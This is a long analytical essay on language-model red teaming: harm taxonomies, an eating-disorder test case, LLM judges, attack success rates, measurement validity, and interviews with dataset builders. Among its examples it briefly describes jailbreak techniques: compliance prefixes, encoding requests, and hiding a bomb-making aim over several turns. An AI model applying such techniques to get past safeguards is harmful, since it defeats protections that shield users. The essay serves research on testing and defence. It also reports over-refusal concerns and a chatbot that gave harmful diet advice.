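# Why red teaming of language models stays inside computer science, and what interdisciplinary red teaming would need

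## What red teaming is, and what would make it interdisciplinary

Red teaming means attacking a system in a deliberate, structured way to find its weak points before someone else does. In artificial intelligence, it means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or wrongly so that its developers can fix the flaws. Much of this work now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write text in reply to a user's message (the prompt).

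The name comes from military exercises. In the early nineteenth century, Prussian officers played a tabletop war game called Kriegsspiel, in which blue pieces stood for their own army and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation kept the colours during the Cold War, when a red team played the Soviet Union in simulations it ran for the US government. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from there to the US National Security Agency, whose independent evaluators began playing the attacker against classified computer systems in the 1980s, and then to commercial computer security. AI developers adopted the idea several years before the current generation of chatbots, and it quickly became a normal step in their work after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The following summer, more than 2,000 volunteers tried to make chatbots misbehave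 at DEF CON, a hacker conference (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*).

Red teaming of language models only loosely follows the security practice it borrows from. A security tester tries to get into a particular network and usually knows whether the attempt worked. There is much less agreement on what it means to "break" a chatbot. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reported from a workshop of academics, officials and company staff that the field had no agreed best practices, and that some testers think red teaming need not involve playing an adversary. What counts as success affects who should take part. Security skills are enough to recognise a stolen password, but to recognise that a chatbot has given a fifteen-year-old advice that makes an illness worse, somebody on the team has to know the illness.

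A teenager who asks a chatbot for help losing weight may have an eating disorder such as anorexia nervosa, and may not mention it or even know it. When researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds, ChatGPT gave one of them a dangerously restrictive diet plan within 20 minutes, according to the group's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?*. To test a chatbot for this problem, a team would choose the harms to look for, write the attacks, run them, judge the outputs, report the results and fix what it found.

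### Choosing the harms

Testers start from a harm taxonomy, a list of categories that defines what counts as harmful in the test, typically including violence, hate speech and self-harm. Gillespie and colleagues point out that early red teams at AI companies had to draw up their own lists while the designers were still wondering which harms to probe for.

Whether a test catches a bad answer to the diet question depends heavily on its list of harms. The first AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes standard tests, had an eating-disorder category, but it covered only content that enables, encourages or endorses intentional self-harm. *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) notes that the category explicitly excluded dieting advice and negative body image, although both are well-documented risk factors. Under that definition, a chatbot could give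 the teenager a strict meal plan and pass the test.

Winecoff and Klyman built a different list by interviewing 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates who specialise in eating disorders. Some of its seven categories would occur to most people, such as encouraging disordered behaviour or helping someone hide symptoms. Others are less obvious, such as directing too much attention to the body or giving generalised health advice. The clinicians included general advice because a recommendation that is correct for the public can be wrong for a particular person. People with anorexia may take a remark about "normal" eating as a rule to obey. One psychologist pointed out that a doughnut is a poor breakfast for someone with diabetes but could be the healthiest choice for someone with anorexia. The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm, so a team that consults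 a clinician should not expect to get a finished list.

A computer scientist can decide alone which model and version to test and how many prompts the budget allows. Judging whether ordinary diet advice belongs among the harms requires clinical knowledge. But clinical training does not settle how far to restrict such advice for everybody to protect a minority, because that is partly a question of values.

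### Writing and running the attacks

The testers then write prompts meant to draw out each harm. A collection of such prompts, or of whole conversations, is an adversarial dataset. Many teams reuse an existing one. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the well-known datasets differ in their definitions of harm. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, human raters' preferences determine what is harmful. In AdvBench, harm is whatever violates the model's own safety constraints, while HarmBench uses a standard taxonomy. A team that reuses one of these datasets also adopts its definition of harm, often without discussing it.

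Some attack-writing is purely technical. A jailbreak is a change to a prompt, or to the model's settings, that gets the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The attacker might add an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or convert the request into a computer encoding. Jailbreaks are of limited use for testing the diet case, because the teenager is not attacking the model. The danger comes from an everyday question whose right answer depends on the situation of the person asking.

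For *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) consulted clinicians in designing prompts that test for this kind of danger. Each prompt joins a context to a request. The context might be a plain wish to eat well, a disclosed eating disorder or a misleading cover story, such as asking on behalf of a friend. The request might be an ordinary question or a demand for a severely restricted meal plan. Varying the two separately shows which of them changes the model's behaviour. "I have anorexia. Can I eat butter?" combines a risky context with a request that looks harmless. A program produced 11,712 prompts from templates like this, varying the gender, disorder and food. The program can be written without clinical knowledge, but it takes that knowledge to recognise that a request for permission to eat is worth testing.

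In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) took their questions from an online eating-disorder forum. In one typical post, which they paraphrase, the writer is close to "my UGW" and wants to lose weight quickly. UGW stands for "ultimate goal weight", an abbreviation common in such communities, and a tester who does not know it will take the writer for an impatient dieter.

Running the attacks is the most self-contained part of the exercise. The team fixes the model's settings, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the wording), then sends the prompts and stores the replies. Because of this randomness, the same prompt may fail once and succeed the next time, so the team must decide how many times to try each one. If a prompt produces a harmful reply in one try out of ten on average, ten independent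 tries will produce at least one harmful reply about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65).

The length of the exchange is one decision at this stage that does call for outside knowledge. In single-turn testing the team examines the reply to one prompt, while in multi-turn testing it examines a whole conversation. Several of the specialists whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed worried about repeated exchanges that gradually lead a person further into the disorder, which a single-turn test cannot detect.

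### Judging the outputs

Somebody now has to decide which replies were harmful. With thousands of them to read, teams often turn to an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. They then summarise the grades as an attack success rate: the share of attempts that, in the judge's assessment, produced a harmful output. In the notation of Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a judge J looks at a response R to a prompt P and returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. For n attempts, with one response each, the rate is

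ASR = [J(R₁; P₁) + J(R₂; P₂) + … + J(Rₙ; Pₙ)] / n

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish J from s, the criterion that an ideal judge would apply, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks a stated policy. A red team observes J but wants to know about s. The criterion itself can also be bad. Their deliberately absurd example is a test that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as undesirable, which one could measure precisely without learning anything about safety.

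Suppose the chatbot gives the teenager a low-calorie meal plan in a warm, encouraging tone and ends by recommending a visit to the doctor. A judge told to look for open encouragement of self-harm would probably pass the reply. Wang and colleagues, whose team included an eating-disorder specialist, wrote rules that grade a reply by its likely effect on a vulnerable user, whatever its tone. Under these rules, adding a disclaimer does not make harmful advice acceptable. For each of Winecoff and Klyman's seven categories, the judge marks the reply as high, medium or low risk, or as a refusal. The researchers report refusals separately, so a chatbot cannot get a good safety score by declining to answer.

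Clinicians may also have in mind an answer that is neither simple compliance nor refusal. If asked "Why do I need this many calories?", one of Winecoff and Klyman's experts would avoid debating the number and respond to the uncertainty behind the question, perhaps by asking what it means to the person to nourish themselves. Someone has to describe that kind of answer to the judge before it can be rewarded.

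Once the rules exist, a computer scientist can have a machine apply them many thousands of times. But clinicians still have to grade replies themselves to check whether the machine grades as they would. Pucci and colleagues had a clinician on their team review 268 pairs of prompts and replies for a similar reason.

### Reporting and fixing

A useful report gives the prompts, settings and success criteria along with the success rate. CSET stresses that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does. A low success rate on diet prompts therefore supports little more than a claim about those prompts, on that version of the model, under that judge. Deciding how much detail to publish is harder, because people in pro-eating-disorder communities could also use a list of working prompts. A former analyst at Graphika, a company that studies online networks, told Winecoff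 and Klyman that people in these communities are adept at evading moderation and open about sharing their methods.

Majumdar and colleagues describe the repair stage as a cycle in which an organisation tracks problems, ranks them by risk, changes the system and checks that the change has not caused new problems. In the diet case, the easiest change would be to have the chatbot refuse every question about food and weight. Wang and colleagues argue against this because blanket refusal may treat ordinary concerns as illness and deny people useful guidance. Engineers can build either version and measure how often it refuses, but they cannot learn from those measurements whether refusing too often or too rarely is worse for the teenager.

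Decisions made after the test can also undo the experts' work. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States ran a chatbot called Tessa, which by the association's account was supposed to give only prewritten replies. Specialists had vetted the original replies, but this gave them no control over later changes to the software, and the technology provider switched Tessa to a generative model without telling the association. Tessa began to offer weight-loss advice, and the association shut it down in 2023 after an outcry on social media.

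### Who the outsiders are

Social scientists and humanities scholars study language, groups, institutions and the categories people use. For the diet test, a linguist could examine how teenagers phrase such questions. A sociologist might notice that all the prompts assume a thin, white, female user, a stereotype about eating disorders that Winecoff and Klyman's experts list as a separate risk. These fields also supply methods. The analysis of attack success rates by Chouldechova and colleagues draws on measurement theory from the social sciences, which deals with whether a number measures what it is supposed to.

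A domain expert has professional or scholarly knowledge of the field in which the harm would occur. Here that means a psychiatrist, psychologist or dietitian. For a question about poison gas, it would be a chemist, who can tell whether the model's instructions would work. The categories overlap, since a sociologist is the domain expert when the harm is social stigma, for example.

Lived experience is knowledge a person has from belonging to a group or being in a situation, rather than from professional training. Someone who has had an eating disorder may know which friendly-sounding reply they would have taken as permission to eat less. Winecoff and Klyman interviewed professionals and advocates because such people can identify broad patterns, while accepting that people with lived experience could offer valuable insights. That is a reasonable way to begin a taxonomy, but it may miss what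 patients hide from their clinicians, which could be a lot with disorders that involve so much concealment. However, recruiting people for their experience can harm them. Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised communities to elaborate on their own marginalisation can easily become transactional, and spending days writing prompts about food restriction might put the health of a person in recovery at risk.

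### Service, advice and joint design

A clinician who joins a project may be able to change much or little of it. Andrew Barry, Georgina Born and Gisa Weszkalnys examined this issue in "Logics of Interdisciplinarity" (2008), a study of environmental research, ethnography in the IT industry and collaborations between artists and scientists. Vienni-Baptista, Fletcher and Lyall (2023) reprint its central argument in *Foundations of Interdisciplinary and Transdisciplinary Research*.

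Barry, Born and Weszkalnys use the term "subordination-service mode" for work in which one discipline supplies what another lacks, and the other stays in charge. A dietitian has a service role in red teaming when engineers have already fixed the harm categories and ask for fifty prompts or three hundred labels. The dietitian's work improves the data without changing the question being studied. The roles can also be reversed, with engineers serving ethnographers. Computer science has the service role when a psychiatrist designs a chatbot study and hires a programmer to send the prompts.

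In advice, which is not one of their modes, the outsider sees the plan but has no authority over it. The engineers show their taxonomy to the dietitian, who says it should include dieting advice, and the engineers then decide whether to add it. The dietitian may reshape the whole test or have no effect on it.

In joint design, several disciplines decide together what to test, how to judge it and what to do about the results. This is closest to what Barry, Born and Weszkalnys call the integrative-synthesis mode, in which disciplines combine on fairly equal terms. For the diet test, clinicians and engineers would agree on the harm list and the grading rules, and the clinicians would keep a say over later changes to the chatbot, which Tessa's specialists lacked. Integration doesn't guarantee fresh thinking, because a model that everyone shares can also keep new questions out.

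Barry, Born and Weszkalnys also describe an agonistic-antagonistic mode, which grows out of opposition to the assumptions of existing disciplines. A clinician might object that refusal is the wrong measure of safety, or that no general-purpose chatbot should advise minors on their weight. A service role doesn't allow for such objections, because they challenge the question the engineers set, but a truly joint design has to allow for them.

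Many writers reserve "interdisciplinary" for work that integrates several perspectives, and call work "multidisciplinary" when disciplines cooperate but remain unchanged. Barry, Born and Weszkalnys use "interdisciplinary" for the whole range of such work. By their usage, even a commissioned batch of clinical labels would count. That is a low bar, but none of the 22 makers and users of red-teaming datasets whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming. By the stricter usage, the diet test becomes interdisciplinary when the clinician's knowledge can change the harm list, the definition of a bad answer or the repair.

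## The calls for other disciplines and the arguments behind them

Researchers were asking for help from outside computer science before red teaming of language models became routine, but they have asked for quite different things. Some want people from other disciplines to help test AI systems. Others want them to study the testers, as a sociologist might study nurses or police officers. Meeting the second request would not necessarily meet the first, because universities could publish many studies of red teamers without any sociologist joining a red team.

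### What the calls ask for

The best-known call, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, is about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want, rather than red teaming. One way to teach a system human values is to ask people many questions about what is better or worse, then train it on their answers. The answers will be poor wherever people are biased or lack the knowledge to judge. Irving and Askell hoped to improve them through debate, in which two AI systems argue for rival answers and a person decides which won. Debate only helps if honest arguments tend to win. AI systems in 2019 could not yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed testing this with people in all three roles and no machine learning involved.

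Their own informal trials showed why they wanted experienced experimenters. In one debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and believed the debater who was lying, while the honest debater did not know the judge was confused. In the next trial, they let a judge ask questions throughout. They admitted that they lacked experience outside machine learning, so they could not say precisely which experiments to run. They hoped to recruit from fields including experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics and political science, and they invited social scientists to apply for full-time jobs when they announced the paper on OpenAI's website.

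Irving and Askell called for a narrower group than the title "AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" suggests. They wanted people who could run careful experiments on human judgment, and their list of fields leaves out sociology, anthropology and linguistics. Some of their questions still apply directly to red teaming, where people also have to judge what a machine has written. For instance, they asked whether training makes people better judges, and whether someone who judges well on one subject will do so on another.

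Four years later, Friedler, Singh and colleagues (2023) examined red teaming itself in *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society on the public red-teaming event at DEF CON. Participants worked through 21 fixed challenges. One was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, and more than a thousand submissions succeeded. Another was to make it assert that people of a certain group are less valuable than others. Friedler and colleagues concluded that red teaming works well for flaws anyone can recognize, such as a leaked card number, but badly for contested matters such as fairness, where people will dispute whether the test has found anything.

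They thought it critical to widen the range of participants, but a company could not meet their other requests just by hiring people from other disciplines. They mainly asked for other kinds of oversight alongside red teaming, such as impact assessments, external audits and public consultation. They also wanted outsiders to have access to the systems, red teams to be open about what they cannot assess, and organisations to set aside staff and money for fixes before testing begins.

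*The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) called for research on red teamers themselves. It proposed a one-day workshop at a computing conference for 20 to 30 people from fields such as sociology, philosophy, psychology and labour studies. Its themes were the changing meaning of red teaming, the working arrangements behind it and its effects on the people who do it. The organisers included the leaders of red-teaming work at OpenAI and Microsoft. Participants would also do some red teaming themselves, attacking a chatbot for 45 minutes in groups sorted by expertise, and then spend two hours drafting research agendas and toolkits. The organisers hoped the workshop would lead to a lasting research network.

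Gillespie and colleagues, three of whom helped organise that workshop, also asked computer scientists and social scientists to study red teaming together. They based their argument on a comparison with content moderation, the work of deciding which posts a social media platform should remove.

Social media companies and AI companies have drawn up very similar lists of harms, including graphic violence, hate speech, harassment and self-harm. In both industries, users' complaints and critical press coverage pushed companies to act, and the companies dealt with the problem internally. Many platforms first relied on their own engineers and other employees, who readily noticed some harms but underestimated others, especially those facing women, marginalised racial and ethnic groups, and people with stigmatised sexual and gender identities. An early rule for moderators was "Feel bad? Take it down",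 so how well it worked depended on the feelings of the person applying it.

The work also harmed the moderators. Some developed post-traumatic stress disorder, some sued their employers, and many large platforms were slow to respond. Gillespie and colleagues think red teamers face a further strain because they have to invent abuse as well as read it. Playing a harasser or a trafficker can lead to moral injury, the distress of acting against one's own moral code. Many scholars studied content moderation, but Gillespie and colleagues suspect that a coordinated network could have changed more, and they want such a network for red teaming.

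The comparison with content moderation is a good reason to look for blind spots in AI red teams, but it doesn't show that they exist. Gillespie and colleagues say their essay does not rest on any particular empirical study. Company secrecy also keeps outsiders from learning which harms red teams neglect. Red teams may be worse placed than moderators were to notice harms they haven't thought of. Moderators had a constant supply of real posts and complaints that could alert them to such harms, while a red team working before a product's release sees little beyond the attacks its own members and tools come up with.

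*For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025) urges literary scholars to take part in interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model produces its outputs, and suggests the red team as one place to do it. Shoemaker complains that engineers interpret models mainly to correct them. The essay's main example is a set of odd strings, such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", that two researchers came across while examining how GPT models represent words and word fragments. When asked to repeat these strings, the models sometimes replied with insults or nonsense. In the online discussion that followed, some people questioned whether strings with similar numerical representations in a model still have similar meanings. Shoemaker thinks scholars of language and literature could devise better metaphors for these representations.

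Shoemaker's essay calls on literary scholars to join red teams for the sake of interpretation rather than safety. Shoemaker worries that the scholars would be complicit, since a company could use whatever they discovered in its next patch, and does not guarantee that they would do much better than the engineers. The essay would tell a company little about which harms a literary scholar might catch.

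Some practitioners want help from other disciplines. One told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues in an interview that classifying harms often needs domain expertise, and that humanities and social science scholars are more sensitive to certain ideas than computer scientists. In *Organization Matters* (2025), another interview study, a practitioner wanted experts from different fields to write the first test problems, which developers could then use to train automated tools. That sounds like a service role, since the developers might stop needing the experts once they had enough examples.

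### Evaluation as social science measurement

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of what goes wrong when computer scientists design a test alone, which practitioners' hunches and the analogy with moderation do not. *Position* (2025), by the same group, expands the explanation.

Wallach and colleagues point out that social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring things that nobody can observe directly, such as democracy, ideology and media bias. To measure democracy, a political scientist has to decide what the word will mean, choose observable signs of it and record them. Wallach and colleagues think that judging whether a chatbot's output is hateful presents the same problem. They adapt a framework that Robert Adcock and David Collier published in a political science journal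 in 2001, which separates four levels of measurement.

The *background concept* is the full range of meanings people give a term. For hate speech, Wallach and colleagues contrast a practical meaning (speech that promotes violence) with a normative one (speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable social groups).

The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, detailed enough that an observer knows what to look for. *Position* uses the example of text that demeans social groups. The team first picks the groups, such as women and people with disabilities. It then searches social psychology, sociolinguistics and anthropology for linguistic patterns that mark such text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. Finally, it specifies what to count (each occurrence of a pattern) and how to combine the counts (by adding them up).

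The *measurement instrument* is the tool used for counting, such as a trained classifier or a set of guidelines for human annotators. The team also has to choose the annotators. Sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, and crowdworkers (people paid to do small online tasks) would each bring something different. The *measurements* are the resulting numbers.

Suppose two red teams send the same 100 prompts to the same chatbot. Ten of the replies call for violence against a religious minority, and another thirty calmly argue that its members should lose the right to vote. The first team defines hate speech as promoting violence, so it reports an attack success rate of 10 per cent. The second defines it as denying a group's basic standing, so it counts all forty replies and reports 40 per cent. Both teams counted correctly, but someone who saw only the two figures might think they described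 very different chatbots.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers often appear to jump from the background concept straight to the instrument. They cite StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Each gives a general definition of a stereotype and relies on crowdworkers to fill in the rest from their own understanding. Crowdworkers may disagree about whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype, which makes it hard to know what the benchmark's score measures.

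Putting the definition in writing also lets more people dispute it. Someone with a disability might read the list of demeaning patterns and object that it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". They would probably struggle to spot that omission by inspecting a classifier.

Wallach and colleagues then set out seven ways to question whether a measure is valid. Some need mainly data. To check discriminant validity, a team compares its scores for demeaning text with scores for a different concept, such as negative sentiment. If the two sets nearly match, the test may be measuring negative tone rather than contempt for a group. Other checks depend more on knowledge of the subject. Content validity concerns whether the definition covers the most important parts of the concept, which people with relevant expertise are often best placed to judge. Consequential validity concerns the effects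 of using the measure. For example, a filter based on it might suppress replies to disabled people who want help writing about their own lives.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the framework, use it to show how comparisons of attack success rates go wrong. They argue that a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and estimate them accurately.

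One published study reported a success rate of 0.89 for a new attack and 0.31 for an older one against the same model. The new attack drew 392 replies to each harmful request and counted as a success if the most promising one worked, while the older attack drew only one reply. A request with a 1 per cent chance of succeeding on each try has about a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so repetition alone could account for much of the gap. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent undisguised requests to a version of Llama 2, Meta's openly available model, 50 times each at a high-randomness setting, and reached a success rate of 0.83. An earlier study had reported 0.88 for the best of 17 jailbreak methods, but the two teams used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

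An LLM judge can also make two equally safe models look different. If α is the true success rate, the rate that a red team can expect to observe is

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge correctly flags, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 0.5, yet the expected rates under the judge are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if the judge catches 76 per cent of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 per cent of its harmless ones, but catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 30 per cent for the second. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because it is 80 per cent for both systems.

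Sometimes the prompts are flawed. Another study tested models with 160 prompts that it classed as violations of AI companies' usage policies, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten prompts on political activities and found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly acceptable. The original study had nonetheless treated a success rate above 0.80 in this category as a sign that OpenAI's models were failing to follow the company's rules.

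These mistakes show that red teams often measure carelessly, but only some of them show that computer scientists need other disciplines. Anyone with statistical training can make sure that two attacks get the same number of tries. Measuring a judge's errors may take labels from outside computer science, as in the diet test. Knowledge of a place can matter too. Chouldechova and colleagues note that a definition of toxic speech centred on the United States may give invalid results in the United Kingdom. In Canada, a team could keep one definition but would need different instruments for English and French.

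### How well the argument holds up

Applied to red teaming, the measurement argument has five premises:

1. A red team that reports a success rate is measuring something.
2. The thing it measures, such as hate speech or safety, is abstract, and people disagree about what it means.
3. Nobody can measure such a thing validly without first choosing a meaning and the observable signs of it.
4. Machine learning researchers usually omit this step or leave it incomplete.
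5. Social scientists, domain experts and the people affected can supply what is missing.

If all five are true, people from outside computer science should help to define what red teams test and to check the results.

Much red teaming, however, looks for examples of bad behaviour without trying to measure how common it is, and Chouldechova and colleagues say that their argument does not cover such exercises. Somebody still has to recognise the behaviour as bad, so these teams may need a clinician as much as teams that do measure it.

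Some harms also need very little social interpretation. A tester can check whether a model has written a working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw, by running the code against a copy of the software. Wallach and colleagues might reply that technical-sounding concepts also involve hidden choices. One of their examples is regurgitation, in which a model reproduces pieces of its training data. A team has to decide whether a match must be 30 tokens (words or word fragments) long or 50, and whether a translation counts as a copy. These decisions could matter a great deal to a copyright lawyer. The reply is a good one for regurgitation but a weak one for an exploit that plainly runs, which computer scientists seem able to test for without the social sciences.

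A team testing for hate speech clearly has to choose a definition, but a sceptic might say that social critique is too general to provide one. If a sociologist says that chatbots reproduce unequal relations of power, a tester still doesn't know which prompts to send. The work on demeaning text partly answers this by turning a broad idea about dehumanisation into patterns that an annotator can count. Winecoff and Klyman similarly turned clinicians' experience into seven categories of risk. But no prompt can test the objection that a company should have consulted the people affected, or that it should not offer a chatbot to children at all. Such criticism is better taken to public consultation and regulation, as Friedler and colleagues suggest.

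Friedler and colleagues warn that a test for fairness will lead to disputes unless its definition is both precise and broadly agreed. The four-level framework can help with precision, but two groups may each define hate speech carefully and still reject the other's definition. The framework then makes it clear what they disagree about, which is useful to a researcher, but a regulator who has to set a pass mark must still choose between the two definitions.

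The charge that machine learning researchers skip the definition is somewhat too strong. Wallach and colleagues write only that researchers "often appear" to do so, and they find some lightweight definition in benchmarks for mathematical reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks from leading conferences, called for better practice and supplied a checklist. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) treats a review of 445 benchmarks as support for the charge, and concludes that a systematic lack of evidence for validity leaves many of them largely useless or misleading. But a benchmark can have a definition and still lack evidence that it measures the thing defined. The review also covered benchmarks in general rather than red teaming.

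Social scientists and computer scientists have different ideas of validity, which may explain why careful researchers neglect to ask whether they have chosen the right metric. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), social scientists emphasize whether a test captures the abstract concept it claims to measure, while computer scientists are more often concerned with whether a system meets a metric they have already fixed and whether others can reproduce the result.

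Even so, computer scientists might be able to improve their definitions by reading. Adcock and Collier's framework was published in 2001, and anyone can look up the literature on hate speech. Wallach and colleagues largely concede this, telling readers who have no time, money or wish to talk to social scientists that they can use the framework anyway. They add that such conversations are "probably a good idea" when the concept is deeply social and the stakes are high.

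*The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), which is about measurement in economics, suggests why a quick reading may not be enough. AI has made candidate measures easy to generate, so the scarce ingredients are now the theory and domain knowledge needed to say what one is trying to measure. A language model can produce twenty definitions of hate speech in a minute, but a newcomer to the subject may be unable to tell which would miss most of the abuse. This is an argument for domain knowledge, but not necessarily for colleagues from other disciplines, since a diligent computer scientist could acquire that knowledge.

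A colleague from another discipline helps most when the knowledge isn't in print, or when computer scientists don't know what to look for. A computer scientist might well find published criticism of calling disabled people "inspirational", but only after suspecting that the word was a problem. A colleague can also tell the team that it is running the wrong test, which engineers are less likely to learn from books they chose to answer their own question.

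Bringing in social scientists does not guarantee better measurement. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls approaching evaluation "like social scientists" an emerging narrative, and argues that researchers must actually apply the formal models of measurement theory to their results. According to the paper, social scientists and computer scientists have both published models of what language models can do, but none of this work has yet taken a properly interdisciplinary approach.

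Wallach and colleagues argue from principles and examples, and do not report an experiment in which a team that worked with social scientists did better than one that only read their work. They say conversations with outsiders are most useful while a team is defining its concept and while it is questioning the validity of its measurements. If they are right, a red team that has a linguist for one week should have the linguist spend most of it helping to define hate speech, and leave most of the labelling to others.

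## What interviews with practitioners show

Interviews can show whether the makers of a dataset had a linguist they could consult, or thought of asking one, which the published dataset usually does not reveal. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues presented the most relevant interviews in April 2026 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. They asked people who make or reuse adversarial datasets how they define harm, where they get their prompts and how they decide whether an attack has worked.

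### Who took part

The researchers searched for "red teaming" on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and on Papers with Code, which linked machine-learning papers to their software. They looked at about 100 results from each. Three smaller collections added nothing new. They kept work on ordinary language and excluded projects on images, mathematical problems, security exploits and computer code. This left 107 eligible people.

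They ranked these people by how often others had downloaded, starred or cited their work, and sent invitations from the top of the list, split evenly between people who had created a dataset and people who had reused one. Of the 76 people they invited, 22 accepted, including twelve creators and ten reusers. They stopped there because they judged that they had reached saturation, the point at which further interviews add little.

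All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students, and the others included a postdoctoral researcher, an entrepreneur, an undergraduate and a high-school student. They lived in eight countries, including the United States, Singapore, India and South Korea. Only three worked in industry, although the researchers had invited 16 people from industry.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers read the participant's papers and dataset descriptions beforehand so they could ask about particular decisions, which makes it harder for people to idealise their work. One participant said the field had existed for only about a year and a half, since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, so at least some of the interviews probably took place in 2024.

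### Red teaming as a search problem

Twenty of the 22 participants thought of red teaming as a search. There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so the researcher's task is to find an efficient way to reach the ones that make a model fail. People who see the work this way care about the attack success rate, coverage (how much of the space of prompts they have explored) and diversity, since a thousand successful prompts that differ by a word or two amount to one discovery. One participant also worried about efficiency, because every query to a commercial model costs money.

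The other two thought of red teaming as detecting bad content. One used a language model to provoke another into contradicting itself during a dialogue. The other came across an online forum where people discussed how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and studied their attempts to make it produce hate speech. Detection requires someone to label examples as harmful or harmless in advance. The researcher can then report an F1 score, which is high only if a system catches most of the harmful items without wrongly flagging many harmless ones.

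These framings affect how much room there is for other disciplines. A team looking for a faster search can take its definition of harm from elsewhere and still make a contribution that computer scientists will recognise, whereas labelling examples requires a team at least to decide, well or badly, what hate speech is.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute the difference to training. They say people trained in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, see red teaming as a search, while people trained in natural language processing see it as a detection task. Their figures only weakly support this. Fourteen participants described their expertise as language models or natural language processing, but only two people in the whole sample used the detection framing, so at least twelve of the fourteen must have seen red teaming as a search. It seems more likely that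 the search framing had become standard among people who build these datasets, whatever branch of computer science they came from.

Nineteen participants worked on single-turn tests and three on multi-turn ones. One of the three had found that a model that refuses a direct request for bomb-making instructions may give them in detail if the user hides the aim and works toward it over several messages. A fourth participant mentioned having a paper on conversational red teaming, so the count may cover only the projects discussed, not all of the participants' work.

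### Borrowed definitions of harm

Many participants tested against definitions of harm they had not written. Two took harmful instructions from AdvBench. Another drew on BeaverTails, a dataset that sorts malicious questions into 14 categories, and a fourth described having "inherited" a definition of toxicity from an earlier paper on chatbot dialogue. A fifth relied on definitions built into software, using OpenAI's moderation tool to select adversarial prompts and then keeping only those whose replies the safety classifier Llama Guard marked as harmful. Three of these five appear in the study as creators of datasets, so creating a dataset can apparently mean writing new prompts based on someone else's definition of harm.

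Practitioners who borrow material still choose what to include. One participant took mostly prompts about illegal acts because they considered fake news about celebrities less serious. Another, whose team was building a dataset on social stigma, asked people about stigmas and read papers about them. The team then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. That limit is defensible for a dataset about American users, but it remains when people use the dataset elsewhere.

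Participants who collected real conversations sorted them in different ways. One chose 22 categories of risk before testing began, while another read the conversations first and then grouped them into six. Fixing categories in advance makes results easier to compare but can hide unexpected harms. Categories drawn from the conversations can capture those harms, but they depend more on the judgment of the person sorting. Neither participant described getting help from a specialist in the harms concerned.

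Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that people seldom challenged a definition once it was part of a dataset, but complained more readily about repetition. The participant who used BeaverTails said that many of its harmful actions were reworded versions of each other, and one who used AdvBench said the same. Computer scientists can spot repetition without help, but it is much harder for them to notice a missing category, such as the dieting advice that an eating-disorder specialist would look for.

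### Judging millions of replies

Most participants relied on automatic evaluation because they had too much to read. One had run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Another said that human evaluators were too hard to recruit to involve at every step, or even just at the last one.

The practitioners knew that LLM judges had faults. One participant combined three automatic evaluators because none was reliable alone; the simplest looked for harmful words. The same participant found that a language-model judge could score the same prompt differently at different times. Another thought researchers should test a judge on the specific task before using it, and said such scrutiny was lacking.

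Eight participants included some human evaluation. Their evaluators ranged from crowdworkers to students and members of the research team. Most participants reported no particular criteria for choosing evaluators. One described his as well educated, with graduate degrees and a good understanding of English. Such people can tell whether a reply is coherent or sounds offensive, but a degree in an unspecified subject does not equip them to check whether instructions for making a nerve agent are correct.

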